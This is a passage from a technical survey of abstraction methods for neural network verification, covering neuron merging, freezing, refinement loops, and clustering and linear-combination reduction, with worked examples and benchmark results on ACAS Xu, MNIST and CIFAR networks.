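Liu and colleagues drop the distinction between pos and neg, which the proof above never uses, and sort neurons only into inc and dec. An inc copy then has both positive edges to inc neurons and negative edges to dec neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron has edges of weight 2 and −1 to inc neurons and an edge of weight 4 to a dec neuron. This neuron needs two copies instead of the three it would need with four classes. The rewriting at most doubles the number of neurons and makes more pairs available for merging. Merging until no more pairs can be merged would leave at most two neurons per hidden layer, which can make the abstraction coarser.

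Liu and colleagues introduce a second way to remove a neuron, called Freeze. It replaces an inc neuron with an upper bound on its value and a dec neuron with a lower bound. Both changes are safe in the sense of the proof, so they cannot lower the output. The neuron is now a constant, so the tool multiplies it by each outgoing weight, adds the results to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron.

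In the three-neuron network, v₁ is at most 1 and v₃ is at most 2. Freezing both gives

ȳ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 3,

whose maximum is 7. This network has one hidden neuron, just like the fully merged one, and it proves y ≤ 9. Freezing loses nothing here because all three neurons reach their maximum at the same input. Freezing v₂ as well would leave the constant 7, which is the bound that ordinary bound propagation gives.

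Freeze does badly when neurons need to cancel each other. Let x lie between 0 and 1 and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.9x) − 1.9·ReLU(x),

with three separate hidden neurons, so that y is always 0. The first two are inc. Merging them gives 2·ReLU(x) − 1.9·ReLU(x) = 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. Freezing them at 1 and 0.9 gives 1.9 − 1.9x, which reaches 1.9 at x = 0. The merged neuron still depends on x, so most of the cancellation survives.

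Liu and colleagues' tool chooses between merging neurons and applying Freeze. It estimates each neuron's value as the midpoint of its bounds and picks the neuron with the smallest estimate, assuming that this neuron contributes least to the output. It then estimates how much accuracy Freeze and each possible merge would lose, and applies the operation with the smallest estimated loss. The estimate for Freeze is half the distance between the neuron's bounds. The estimate for a merge depends on the relative change in the incoming weights and on the estimated values of the two neurons.

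Recalculating the bounds after every step would be slow. Liu and colleagues proved that the original network's bounds are enough, even if the tool merges and freezes neurons in any order. Doing all the freezes first, starting with the last layer, would produce the same abstract network. Freezing a neuron in a later layer does not change any value in an earlier one, so the original bounds still hold at each freeze.

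### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer and all neurons share the same few weights. These are usually followed by max-pooling layers, in which each neuron outputs the largest value in a patch. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-Abs, a tool that uses this structure and removes edges instead of merging neurons.

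CNN-Abs first computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron in a chosen layer. It then cuts the incoming edges of these neurons, treats them as extra inputs that can take any value within their bounds, and deletes every hidden neuron that no longer has a path to the output. In the original network, the cut neurons always take values within their bounds, so the abstract network can still produce every original output.

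Cutting neurons loses their relationship to the rest of the network. In an example by Ostrovsky and colleagues, two hidden neurons both equal the input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output is always 0 because its terms cancel. After a cut, one of the neurons can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of x, so the output can reach 2. The abstract network is still precise enough to prove that the output is always below 5, but checking whether the output can reach 1 yields a spurious counterexample.

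The tool finds the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it and disconnects all the neurons there from their inputs. Only that layer and the ones after it remain. If this is too coarse, the tool reconnects some of the neurons, and each brings back only the earlier neurons that feed it, directly or indirectly. In a fully connected network, reconnecting a single neuron would bring back all of every earlier layer, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect the method to remove very few neurons from such networks.

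CNN-Abs and Freeze both replace a computed value with bounds. Freeze can use just one end of the range because the direction that raises the output is known. CNN-Abs does not sort neurons by direction, so it must allow the whole range. Without this sorting, it needs neither the copies nor the single output, and its robustness queries directly compare the correct label's score with the runner-up's. CNN-Abs depends heavily on tight bounds, and Ostrovsky and colleagues developed a better linear approximation of the maximum function. On one small network, this lowered the upper bound on the output from 7 to 6.5.

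### Limits and the objection about reuse

The proof of the merge rule relies on two properties of ReLU: it never decreases as its input grows, and it is never negative. Sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, has both properties, so the same proof would work for it. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, so its values would have to be shifted to make them nonnegative, as with negative inputs. The proof fails for GELU, an activation function common in language models, because GELU falls slightly before it rises. Raising a neuron's input can then raise or lower its value, so the neuron has no fixed direction. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, note that most earlier reduction methods with formal error bounds considered only ReLU, though a few also covered functions like tanh.

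Because of these classes, an abstract network also bounds only one output in one direction. The merged three-neuron network gives an upper bound on y but no lower bound. To get a lower bound, we would have to bound −y from above, which makes all three neurons dec. The merged incoming weights are then min(1, 4, 2) = 1 and min(−2, −1, −3) = −3, so the lower bound on y is a different network, 3·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂). For a property that involves several outputs, added neurons combine those outputs into one number, and the class of every hidden neuron also depends on how they are combined.

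Chau and colleagues object that this makes the method much less flexible, because the property has to be "baked into the network". They add that the abstraction can then be used only to verify that property. Cohen and colleagues hold that the single-output form loses no generality. These claims are compatible, because the method can express a wide range of properties but may need a new abstract network for each.

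The objection is somewhat too strong for networks built only by merging. The merge rule does not use the threshold in the property, and it uses the set of allowed inputs only to ensure that no input is negative. So the network 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) can be reused for any threshold on y and any smaller region of inputs. Likewise, a single merged network could be used to check robustness for every image that a digit classifier labels as 7, since the question is always whether another digit's score can exceed the score for 7. Freeze is more restrictive, because its bounds hold only for the input region used to compute them.

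Rebuilding the abstraction is also fast. Elboher and colleagues found that the time spent choosing which neurons to merge was negligible compared with verification. The lack of reuse probably matters more for the other purposes Chau and colleagues have in mind, such as explaining a network or finding its redundant neurons, because an abstraction for those purposes should describe the whole network rather than one bound on one output.

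Later methods removed the restriction to one output more easily than the dependence on the property. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) say that abstract networks commonly output a set that encloses the original output. A verifier can then compare the lower bound of one label's score with the upper bounds of the others, without extra neurons. Ladner and Althoff's method works this way and accepts any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. It still requires a new reduced network for each specification, although they show that an existing one can be reused in some cases.

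## Refining a merged network after a spurious counterexample

When the verifier finds a spurious counterexample on a merged network, the tool splits one abstract neuron and runs the verifier again. Elboher and colleagues define this refinement step as the reverse of a merge. The split makes the network larger and brings its output closer to the original network's output, but never below it.

### Splitting a group of neurons

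Merging groups the original neurons in each layer and replaces each group with one abstract neuron. Refinement splits one group in two and computes the weights of the two new abstract neurons from the original network.

Let N be the original network, N̄ the merged one and N̄′ the refined one. For every permitted input x,

N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x).

The first inequality holds because N̄′ is the result of merges, which never lower the output. The second holds because merging the two new neurons would turn N̄′ back into N̄, again without lowering the output. So a proof on N̄′ also holds for N, and any upper bound that held for N̄ still holds for N̄′.

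The loop must end because the tool does all its merging before the first check and only splits neurons afterwards. An ACAS Xu network has at most 1,200 hidden neurons after it is rewritten into classes, so fewer than 1,200 splits are enough to undo every merge. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so any counterexample to it is also a counterexample to the original. The loop is sound and complete if the verifier is sound and complete.

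This guarantee is of limited practical use. If the loop runs to the end, it has checked a series of merged networks without reaching a conclusive answer, and its last check is on a network with up to four times as many neurons as the original. Abstraction saves time only if the loop stops early, which depends on choosing good splits.

### Choosing which neuron to split off

Elboher and colleagues choose a split by giving each original neuron a score. Let x be the spurious counterexample and let v be an original neuron that the abstract neuron v̄ represents. The score of v is the largest value, over all neurons u in the previous layer, of

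|w(u, v) − w̄(u, v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|.

Here w and w̄ are the weights in the original and the merged network, and v(x) and v̄(x) are the values of the original neuron v and the abstract neuron v̄ on input x. The first factor measures how badly v̄ fits v in general, and the second measures how far apart their values are on x. The tool splits off the neuron with the highest score. If the counterexample still holds in the refined network, the tool splits again.

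The previous section merged three neurons into one, giving the network ȳ = 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1. This network could not be used to prove y ≤ 9 because of the spurious counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. On this input, v₁ = 1, v₂ = 4 and v₃ = 2, and the abstract neuron has the value 4.

| Neuron split off | Weight difference × value difference | Score | Refined network | Maximum |
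|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 × 3 | 9 | ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 9 |
| v₂ | 0 × 0 | 0 | ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) | 8 |
| v₃ | 2 × 2 | 4 | ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + 2·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 10 |

The tool splits off v₁. The refined network's maximum output is exactly 9, so the verifier proves y ≤ 9 on a network with two hidden neurons instead of three. Splitting off v₃ instead would not have been enough to prove the bound.

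Splitting off v₂ would have been even better, although its score is 0. The score is 0 because v₂ has the largest weights in the group, so the abstract neuron copies it exactly. But those weights also make the abstract neuron too large for v₁ and v₃. The rule would need a second split to prove y ≤ 8, which is also true, and that split would restore the original network. A tool that merged the most similar pair first would have merged v₁ and v₃ before adding v₂, so undoing its last merge would have given the better split.

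### The order of refinement steps

NARv, the tool by Liu and colleagues, has two refinement steps. Split undoes a merge, and Recover restores a neuron the tool had frozen at a constant. Neither step is safe to apply in an arbitrary order.

Split can make the network both larger and less precise, as the four-neuron example from the previous section shows. Neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, and merging a with b before merging c with d leaves a single weight of 5. Suppose a and b have the same incoming weights and both have the value 1 on some input. The merged pair then contributes 5 to the neuron that represents c and d. If the tool separates a and b but keeps c and d merged, the new weights are max(1, 3) = 3 from a and max(4, 2) = 4 from b, which together contribute 7.

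The order of merges does not affect the weights within one layer, but it can across neighbouring layers, contrary to Elboher and colleagues' statement that only the grouping determines the weights. Their inequality N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) holds if the tool always computes the weights as though it had merged the later layers first, but those weights can be looser.

Recover has a similar problem. Suppose the tool froze a neuron at 5, its largest value in the original network, and also merged neurons in earlier layers. The merges might raise the neuron's inputs so much that its formula gives 8. Recovering the neuron would then replace 5 with 8.

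Liu and colleagues prevent both problems with a dependency graph, which records the steps that each merge or freeze depends on:

- A merge depends on the merges that created its two neurons, and on earlier merges in neighbouring layers.
- Every step depends on all freezes in later layers.

NARv may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. In the four-neuron example, the merge of c and d depends on the merge of a and b, so NARv has to separate c and d first. Among the steps it may undo, NARv picks the one with the largest gap, on the counterexample, between the original neurons' values and the value that replaced them. It repeats this until the counterexample disappears.

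### First results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou as the verifier inside their loop and compared the loop with Marabou alone, allowing 20 hours per query. In their first test, they checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The loop solved 58 of the 90 queries, and Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with the loop and 63,671 seconds, almost 18 hours, with Marabou alone.

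The second test covered local robustness at 20 inputs per network, with δ = 0.1. Plain Marabou solved 893 of the 900 queries, while the loop solved 805. On the queries both solved, the loop was usually much faster, with a median time of 0.026 seconds compared with Marabou's 15.07. These medians exclude the unsolved queries, which took 20 hours each, for a total of 1,900 hours on the loop's 95 and 140 hours on Marabou's 7.

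*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reran these benchmarks and found problems with both tests. On 28 of the first 90 queries, the loop declared a merged network safe when it was not. Some developers of Marabou and the loop confirmed the error and traced it to networks that contain both very small and very large weights. Merging probably makes such networks more common because it adds up outgoing weights. All 90 properties are true of the original networks, so the 28 final answers were right, but their proofs were invalid. Some of the 58 successes from 2020 may have the same flaw.

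Zhao and colleagues also found that almost none of the 900 robustness properties are true, which changes how we should interpret the size of the merged networks. Elboher and colleagues report that the loop solved the robustness queries on networks averaging 104.4 nodes, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs), and take this as a sign that networks contain many unneeded neurons. But a merged network can refute a property without being accurate enough to prove one true. It only has to produce an input that violates the property on the original network.

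### Abstract networks that are larger than the original

On the 90 queries of the first test, where the properties are true, the loop finished on merged networks with an average of 385 nodes, which is more than the original network has. An over-approximation can be larger than the original because the rewriting into four classes can quadruple the number of hidden neurons before any merging starts. Merging reduces the size a lot from the 1,200 neurons of the rewritten network, but without this method only the original network would have to be verified.

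Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. That is plausible, since difficulty depends on how many neurons the verifier has to split on, which a count of neurons doesn't measure. An average can also combine many queries that finished on small networks with a few that the loop refined almost completely. The number of neurons removed is therefore a poor measure of success, and running times and solved queries are more informative.

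Liu and colleagues compared the same loop, by then known as CEGAR-NN, with NARv. They used 900 robustness queries on ACAS Xu for each of four radii, with a limit of one hour per query. They ran CEGAR-NN both with full merging and with merging that stops at the first violation on a sample input.

| Radius δ | NARv: solved (hidden neurons) | CEGAR-NN, stopping early | CEGAR-NN, merging fully |
|---|---|---|---|
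| 0.01 | 888 (271) | 892 (860) | 884 (828) |
| 0.02 | 881 (210) | 815 (882) | 731 (824) |
| 0.03 | 893 (212) | 497 (887) | 368 (784) |
| 0.04 | 886 (229) | 327 (884) | 233 (684) |

The numbers in brackets are averages over the solved queries. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons, so NARv made them 10% to 30% smaller, whereas CEGAR-NN ended with networks more than twice the original size. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the rewriting step, which can quadruple the number of neurons in CEGAR-NN but at most doubles it in NARv.

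Stopping early worked better than merging fully at every radius in this test. But in 2020, Elboher and colleagues found that full merging was almost always faster, so the best starting point seems to depend on the queries. The comparison also did not include plain Marabou, so it shows that NARv improved on CEGAR-NN but not that abstraction helped on these networks.

### NARv on image classifiers

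Liu and colleagues compared NARv with plain verifiers on image classifiers, including one with two hidden layers of 256 neurons that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They checked 25 robustness queries per radius, with a limit of 10 hours, and ran NARv with two verifiers, Marabou and Planet, an older complete verifier. The table gives the number of solved queries and the average time in seconds.

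| Radius δ | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 (60) | 25 (100) | 25 (366) | 25 (119) |
| 0.03 | 22 (7,085) | 25 (972) | 25 (1,182) | 25 (260) |
| 0.04 | 15 (17,063) | 25 (2,458) | 25 (1,143) | 25 (454) |
| 0.05 | 7 (28,465) | 20 (8,057) | 25 (1,276) | 25 (586) |

Abstraction made Marabou slower at the smallest radius, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help on very easy queries. At the larger radii, abstraction helped both verifiers, and at a radius of 0.05 it almost tripled the number of queries Marabou solved.

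On this network, switching the verifier to Planet helped even more than abstraction did. At 0.05, Planet without any abstraction solved all 25 queries in about a sixth of the time that NARv with Marabou needed on average.

The second network had six hidden layers of 100 neurons and classified small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At δ = 0.003, Marabou and Planet each failed on all 12 queries without abstraction, while NARv solved 7 using Marabou and 3 using Planet. This is probably the best evidence for neuron merging, though it comes from one network and a dozen queries per radius.

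### Reusing the verifier's earlier work

In the basic loop, the verifier starts from scratch after every refinement, even though the new network is almost the same as the last one. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a verifier that keeps a record of some of the cases it has already ruled out.

Suppose the abstract inc neuron v represents v₁ and v₂, and the verifier has found no violation in the case where v is active. After the tool splits v, the verifier can skip the case where v₁ and v₂ are both active. Any input that activates both would also activate v, whose incoming weights are at least as large, and would give the merged network an output at least as high. So any violation in this case would also be a violation in the merged network with v active, which the verifier has already ruled out.

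The argument holds only if the verifier made the same choices in both searches for the other neurons in the same layer and for all neurons in earlier layers. In later layers, it must also have fixed every inc neuron as active and every dec neuron as inactive. These conditions limit how often the verifier can skip a case.

In a test on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reusing earlier work reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102, and the average search visited 21.5% fewer states. The new method was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. Its extra bookkeeping took almost 10% of the running time. The searches were short, averaging about seven states, so there was little earlier work to reuse. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the basic loop works with any sound and complete verifier.

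### Tightening the property

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. If the output of the merged network N̄ is always at least d higher than that of the original network N, then proving N̄(x) ≤ c + d is enough to prove N(x) ≤ c. Their tool, CEGARETTE, computes d by subtracting an upper bound on the original output from a lower bound on the merged output. If the result is negative, the tool uses d = 0.

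In the example from the previous section, 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) merges into 7·ReLU(10x). For x between 20 and 21, the original output is at most 714 and the merged output lies between 1,400 and 1,470. To prove that the original stays below 800, the basic loop would check whether the merged network also stays below 800, and this check would fail. CEGARETTE adds the minimum gap between the two outputs, d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, to the threshold. The merged network never exceeds the new threshold of 1,486 for these inputs.

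However, the bound of 714 already proves that the original output is at most 800, without any merged network. More generally, the merged network doesn't help prove the property whenever d is positive. Let u be the upper bound on the original output and l the lower bound on the merged output, so that d = l − u. A proof on the merged network must show that its output never exceeds c + l − u. Since that output is at least l, this is possible only if u ≤ c, in which case the bound on the original output already proves the property. If u > c, every permitted input is a counterexample to the tightened query.

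CEGARETTE still finished far more queries than CEGAR-NN in the experiments, 2,674 against 1,618. It finished fewer on one of the three MNIST networks (529 against 595) but had its largest gain on another (718 against 230). On ACAS Xu, it finished 851 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 397. Cohen and colleagues took the ACAS Xu properties from the 2020 robustness test, where nearly all of them are false, so most of the gain on ACAS Xu must come from finding real violations sooner rather than from better proofs.

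The CEGAR-NN baseline is also puzzling. In the residual reasoning experiments, CEGAR-NN solved 784 of 900 robustness queries on the same networks with the same time limit and processor model, so either the queries or the settings must have differed. Because Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE only with CEGAR-NN, their results don't show whether CEGARETTE beats plain Marabou, which had solved 893 such queries in 2020 with a longer time limit.

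### Attacking the merged network first

Using a verifier to find counterexamples takes a lot of computation, even on a coarse network that has many of them. Zhao and colleagues instead use an adversarial attack, which starts from a random permitted input and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the attack finds a counterexample on the merged network, the tool tests it on the original network and refines the merged one if the counterexample is spurious. The tool calls the verifier only when the attack fails. A true property still needs at least one verifier call, because an attack can't prove that no counterexample exists.

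The tool also uses the attack to build the first merged network. It keeps merging until the attack finds a violation, then undoes the last merge. On the 90 queries from 2020, with a three-hour limit, this change alone raised the number of solved queries from 41 to 55. Running the attack before each verification raised it to 62, and the tool then averaged exactly one verifier call per query.

On the 900 robustness queries, attacking before verification raised the number solved from 860 to 877 and made the tool about 30 times faster on average. The attack refuted most of these properties without calling the verifier. An attack on the original network might have refuted many of them just as quickly, so this speed-up is weaker evidence for abstraction than the result on the 90 true properties.

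### How much gradual refinement contributes

With one verifier call per true property, most of the benefit comes from starting with a suitable merged network, and little from learning from failed proofs. Results on convolutional networks agree. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three MNIST classifiers with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, using 100 images and three radii for each classifier. CNN-Abs refines by reconnecting neurons it had cut off from their inputs. In each query, they checked whether the second most likely label could overtake the first.

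CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many of the 900 queries as plain Marabou within an hour. On the queries that both solved, its mean running time was 15.7% lower and its median 24.6% lower. Nearly all the advantage came from true properties, including 61 that plain Marabou failed to prove in time. CNN-Abs usually proved true properties on a small network after few refinements. When a property was false, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective.

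One likely reason is that cutting off a whole layer leaves the image with no effect on the output. A counterexample on this network consists of values for the cut neurons, and the accompanying image could be any permitted one, so it will rarely be a real violation. In a merged ACAS Xu network, the input still determines the output, so a counterexample is more likely to be real.

Ostrovsky and colleagues also tested five rules for deciding which neurons to reconnect first. One favours neurons near the centre of the image, and another favours neurons with high average values on images with the same label. They included a random order for comparison. The choice made little difference to the number of queries solved.

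### Results with older verifiers

All of these experiments predate Marabou 2.0 and used Marabou, first released in 2019, or Planet, from 2017. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test NARv with verifiers based on abstract interpretation, which propagate bounds through the network and are faster but incomplete. The results therefore show that merging helped some verifiers of that period on hard queries, but not how much it would help a current verifier.

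The evidence is mixed on whether merging would still save time with a faster verifier. A faster verifier makes hard queries easy, and on the easiest MNIST queries merging added more time than it saved when Marabou was the verifier. But Planet was much faster than Marabou on the harder MNIST queries, and NARv still cut Planet's average time by more than half at every radius.

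## Grouping neurons that behave alike on data

A tool that merges neurons by their incoming weights can miss neurons that behave alike on real inputs. In MNIST images, for example, the corner pixels are always black and contribute nothing to a neuron's sum, so two neurons in the first hidden layer could have very different weights for those pixels and still take the same value on every digit. DeepAbstract, the tool by Ashok and colleagues, therefore compares neurons by their values on sample inputs.

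This approach can remove many neurons with little loss of accuracy, but it is harder to use in a proof. A robustness query may allow the corner pixels to change, and the samples do not show how the two neurons would then differ. Most methods for compressing a network do not guarantee that properties of the smaller network hold for the original (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020), but DeepAbstract is meant to provide that guarantee.

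### How DeepAbstract merges neurons

DeepAbstract works through the hidden layers from first to last. In each layer, it does the following:

1. Run the network on the sample inputs and list each neuron's values.
2. Group the neurons by k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters so that the points in each cluster lie close together.
3. Keep the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster as its representative and delete the others.
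4. Add the outgoing weights of the deleted neurons to those of the representative.

Suppose neuron p has the values 2.0, 0 and 1.0 on three images, and neuron q has the values 2.1, 0 and 0.9. Their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 0.5 and 0.3. If the tool keeps p and deletes q, p's new weight is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. On the first image, p then contributes 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, while p and q together contributed 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.1 = 1.63.

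The output of DeepAbstract's merged network can be higher or lower than the original network's, because each group's representative neuron keeps its own incoming weights. Unlike the merged networks of Elboher and colleagues, this network is therefore not an over-approximation, and a proof on it needs a separate bound on the error to carry over to the original.

DeepAbstract picks the number of clusters with a binary search that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold. This requires representative data. Ashok and colleagues left out the ACAS Xu networks partly because the training data for those networks is not easily available.

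The merged network can be verified directly and deployed in place of the original, which avoids the question of whether guarantees transfer between the two. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, verification of the original timed out after an hour, while verification of the merged network took less than 21 minutes. The merged network was only 0.01 percentage points less accurate. If the original stays in use, any proof about the merged network must also hold for the original.

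### The error recursion

Ashok and colleagues first bound the error on the sample inputs. Let err⁽ˡ⁾ be the list of differences between the merged and the original network's values in layer l, and let W⁽ˡ⁾ be the table of weights from layer l to the next. Let ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ contain each neuron's distance from its representative in layer l + 1. Then

|err⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾| ≤ |W⁽ˡ⁾ err⁽ˡ⁾| + ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which the weights can enlarge but ReLU cannot. The second term is the new error from merging neurons in layer l + 1. ε uses the Euclidean distance between two neurons' lists of values, which is at least as large as their difference on any single sample.

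When we apply this formula layer after layer, we have to use the absolute values of the weights, because after the first step we know only a bound on each error and not its sign. For example, if two neurons have errors of up to 0.1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the errors can add up to 0.2, but multiplying the bounds by the signed weights gives 0. On the samples, we don't need a bound, since running both networks gives the exact difference.

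A second theorem by Ashok and colleagues covers inputs changed by δ and bounds the total error by |W̃⁽ᴸ⁾ … W̃⁽¹⁾ δ| plus the error on the unchanged sample, where the W̃ are the merged network's weights. This bound can fail even when no neurons are merged. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product of the weights is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound on the change in y is 0, but y rises by 0.1 when x rises from 1 to 1.1. The theorem also compares the merged network on the changed input with the original on the unchanged one, whereas robustness depends on the original network's output on the changed input.

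### Lifting a DeepPoly proof

Ashok and colleagues expected these error bounds to be too coarse for useful guarantees, so they also developed a way to transfer, or "lift", a proof by DeepPoly. DeepPoly is a sound but incomplete verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over a whole region of inputs. The lifting method widens these bounds by ε in each layer to account for the deleted neurons. The upper bounds û for a hidden layer are

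û = max(0, W̃₊(û′ + ε) + W̃₋(l̂′ − ε) + b).

Here û′ and l̂′ are the upper and lower bounds for the previous layer, b is the list of biases, and W̃₊ and W̃₋ contain the positive and negative weights of the merged network. The formula for the lower bounds swaps û′ + ε and l̂′ − ε.

In a small example by Ashok and colleagues, DeepPoly shows that one label's score is at least 5 and the other's is at most 4, so the merged network is robust. Lifting changes these bounds to 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε. The proof carries over only if 5 − 2ε is greater than 4 + ε, so ε must be below 1/3.

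They tested the method on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. DeepPoly proved the original network robust for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. The table gives the results after merging. The reduction rate is the share of hidden neurons removed.

| Neurons removed from four successive layers | Reduction rate | Proofs lifted to the original | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
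| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

The best setting removed 14.7% of the neurons and reduced the running time by a quarter, but two fewer proofs succeeded. Clustering took 13 seconds and lifting took 5, so verification still took nearly all the time.

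The number of lifted proofs fell sharply at higher reduction rates because the widened bounds became too loose. At a 19.4% reduction, DeepPoly still proved the merged network robust for 196 images, but none of these proofs carried over to the original network. Removing neurons from earlier layers did more harm, probably because the error then passed through more layers. Removing ten more neurons from the first of the four layers reduced the number of lifted proofs by five, but removing 25 more from the second did not reduce it until that layer had lost 50.

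### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Clustering can only merge neurons that have nearly the same values. LiNNA, the tool by Chau and colleagues, can also remove a neuron whose values are close to a linear combination of other neurons' values.

Suppose neuron a has the values 1, 2 and 0 on three inputs, neuron b has 0, 1 and 3, and neuron c has 2, 5 and 3. No two of these lists are close, but c = 2a + b on all three inputs. If c has an outgoing weight of 3, LiNNA can delete c, add 2 × 3 = 6 to a's outgoing weight and add 1 × 3 = 3 to b's. The next layer receives the same sum on these inputs.

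The equation c = 2a + b has the form of a predicate on the activation vector. In the earlier example of predicate abstraction, a + b = 1 held for every permitted input, and the proof relied on this. LiNNA's equation is only known to hold on the sampled inputs, so it could fail on another input, for instance if one of the three neurons switches between active and inactive.

LiNNA first chooses a *basis*, the set of neurons to keep in each layer. The faster of its two methods keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the samples. The slower one repeatedly looks for the neuron whose removal does the least damage. For each deleted neuron, LiNNA then usually finds the coefficients by orthogonal projection, which minimises the sum of squared differences on the samples. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, the fast method took about 1 second on average and the slow one took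 47. Both gave better accuracy than DeepAbstract at every reduction rate, and the slow method was somewhat more accurate than the fast one.

### Comparing behaviour with comparing weights

Chau and colleagues also tested whether comparing neurons by their values works better than comparing them by their weights. They ran LiNNA both ways and compared it with DeepAbstract, which uses values, and with a method that merges neurons with nearly equal incoming weights. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, the two value-based methods generally preserved accuracy better than the two weight-based ones. DeepAbstract shared this advantage, so it doesn't come only from LiNNA's use of linear combinations.

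One probable reason is that comparing weights treats all incoming connections alike, even those that carry no signal on real data. If two neurons differ only in their weights for the corner pixels, a weight-based method treats them as different, while a value-based method treats them as identical, which is correct for the digits in the test set.

However, testing on images from the same dataset favours methods that use that dataset to choose what to merge. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based methods depend on later inputs being similar to the samples, whereas weight-based methods can give guarantees for any input. They didn't connect LiNNA to a verifier, so these results concern only accuracy.

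### Refinement in LiNNA

LiNNA can restore a deleted neuron when it finds a counterexample, which in these experiments was an image that the original and the reduced network labelled differently. Restoring a neuron removes the extra weights from the basis neurons and brings back its original outgoing weights. The tool also has to adjust its incoming weights if neurons in the previous layer are still missing. Chau and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which neuron to restore:

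- The difference-guided rule restores the neuron whose value on the counterexample is furthest from the linear combination that replaced it.
- The gradient-guided rule simulates one training step that would bring the reduced network's output closer to the original's. It favours neurons whose restoration would change their values in the same direction as that step, and by a large amount.
- The look-ahead rule tries restoring each deleted neuron and picks the one that brings the two outputs closest together.

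They removed half the neurons from several MNIST networks and repaired 1,000 counterexamples for each. Look-ahead typically restored only one or two neurons per image, fewer than the other rules, but took about 4 seconds on average. The difference-guided rule restored the most neurons and took less than a second.

The ranking changed when they measured accuracy on the whole test set. They removed more neurons than necessary from a network with five layers of 100 neurons, then used each rule to restore 10% of the neurons. The difference-guided rule gave better accuracy than both look-ahead and removing the smaller number of neurons from the start. Look-ahead's repairs may fit individual images too closely.

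LiNNA's refinement makes the abstract network agree with the original on the counterexamples it repairs, but the two may still disagree on other inputs. So unlike the CEGAR loop, this process does not end in a proof about the original network.

### LiNNA's error bound

Chau and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the outputs of the two networks:

‖Ñ(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), where a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

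L is the number of layers, including input and output, and ‖W‖ measures the size of the largest weight table. λ limits how much an activation function can enlarge a difference, and is 1 for ReLU. ε bounds the difference between a deleted neuron and its replacement, and η accounts for how replacements pass on errors from earlier layers.

The bound grows very quickly with depth. For a network with six hidden layers and a = 5, the fraction multiplies b by 19,531. Chau and colleagues describe the bound as "still not very practical".

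The definition of η also contains an error. It sums coefficients that can cancel, so the stated bound can be too small. Suppose LiNNA replaces a neuron with 10p − 10q. The coefficients sum to 0, so this neuron adds nothing to η. But if earlier replacements lower p by 0.1 and raise q by 0.1, the value of 10p − 10q falls by 2. Summing the absolute values of the coefficients fixes this, since (10 + 10) × 0.1 = 2.

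The theorem applies to a set of inputs X on which ε bounds the differences. In LiNNA, X is a finite set of samples, usually from the training data. Chau and colleagues checked how well the errors generalise by dividing each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training data. For a network with 30% of its neurons removed, the geometric mean of this ratio was very small, but for some neurons the largest ratio was above 1, so their introduction goes too far in stating that the training error "always closely" bounds the error on unseen data. A proof needs a bound on the largest error, which a small average does not provide.

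### Accuracy, sample error and regional error

These experiments and theorems involve three different claims about a reduced network.

The weakest claim about a network with merged neurons is that it has the same accuracy as the original. Two networks that each label 98% of a test set correctly can still disagree on 4% of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones.

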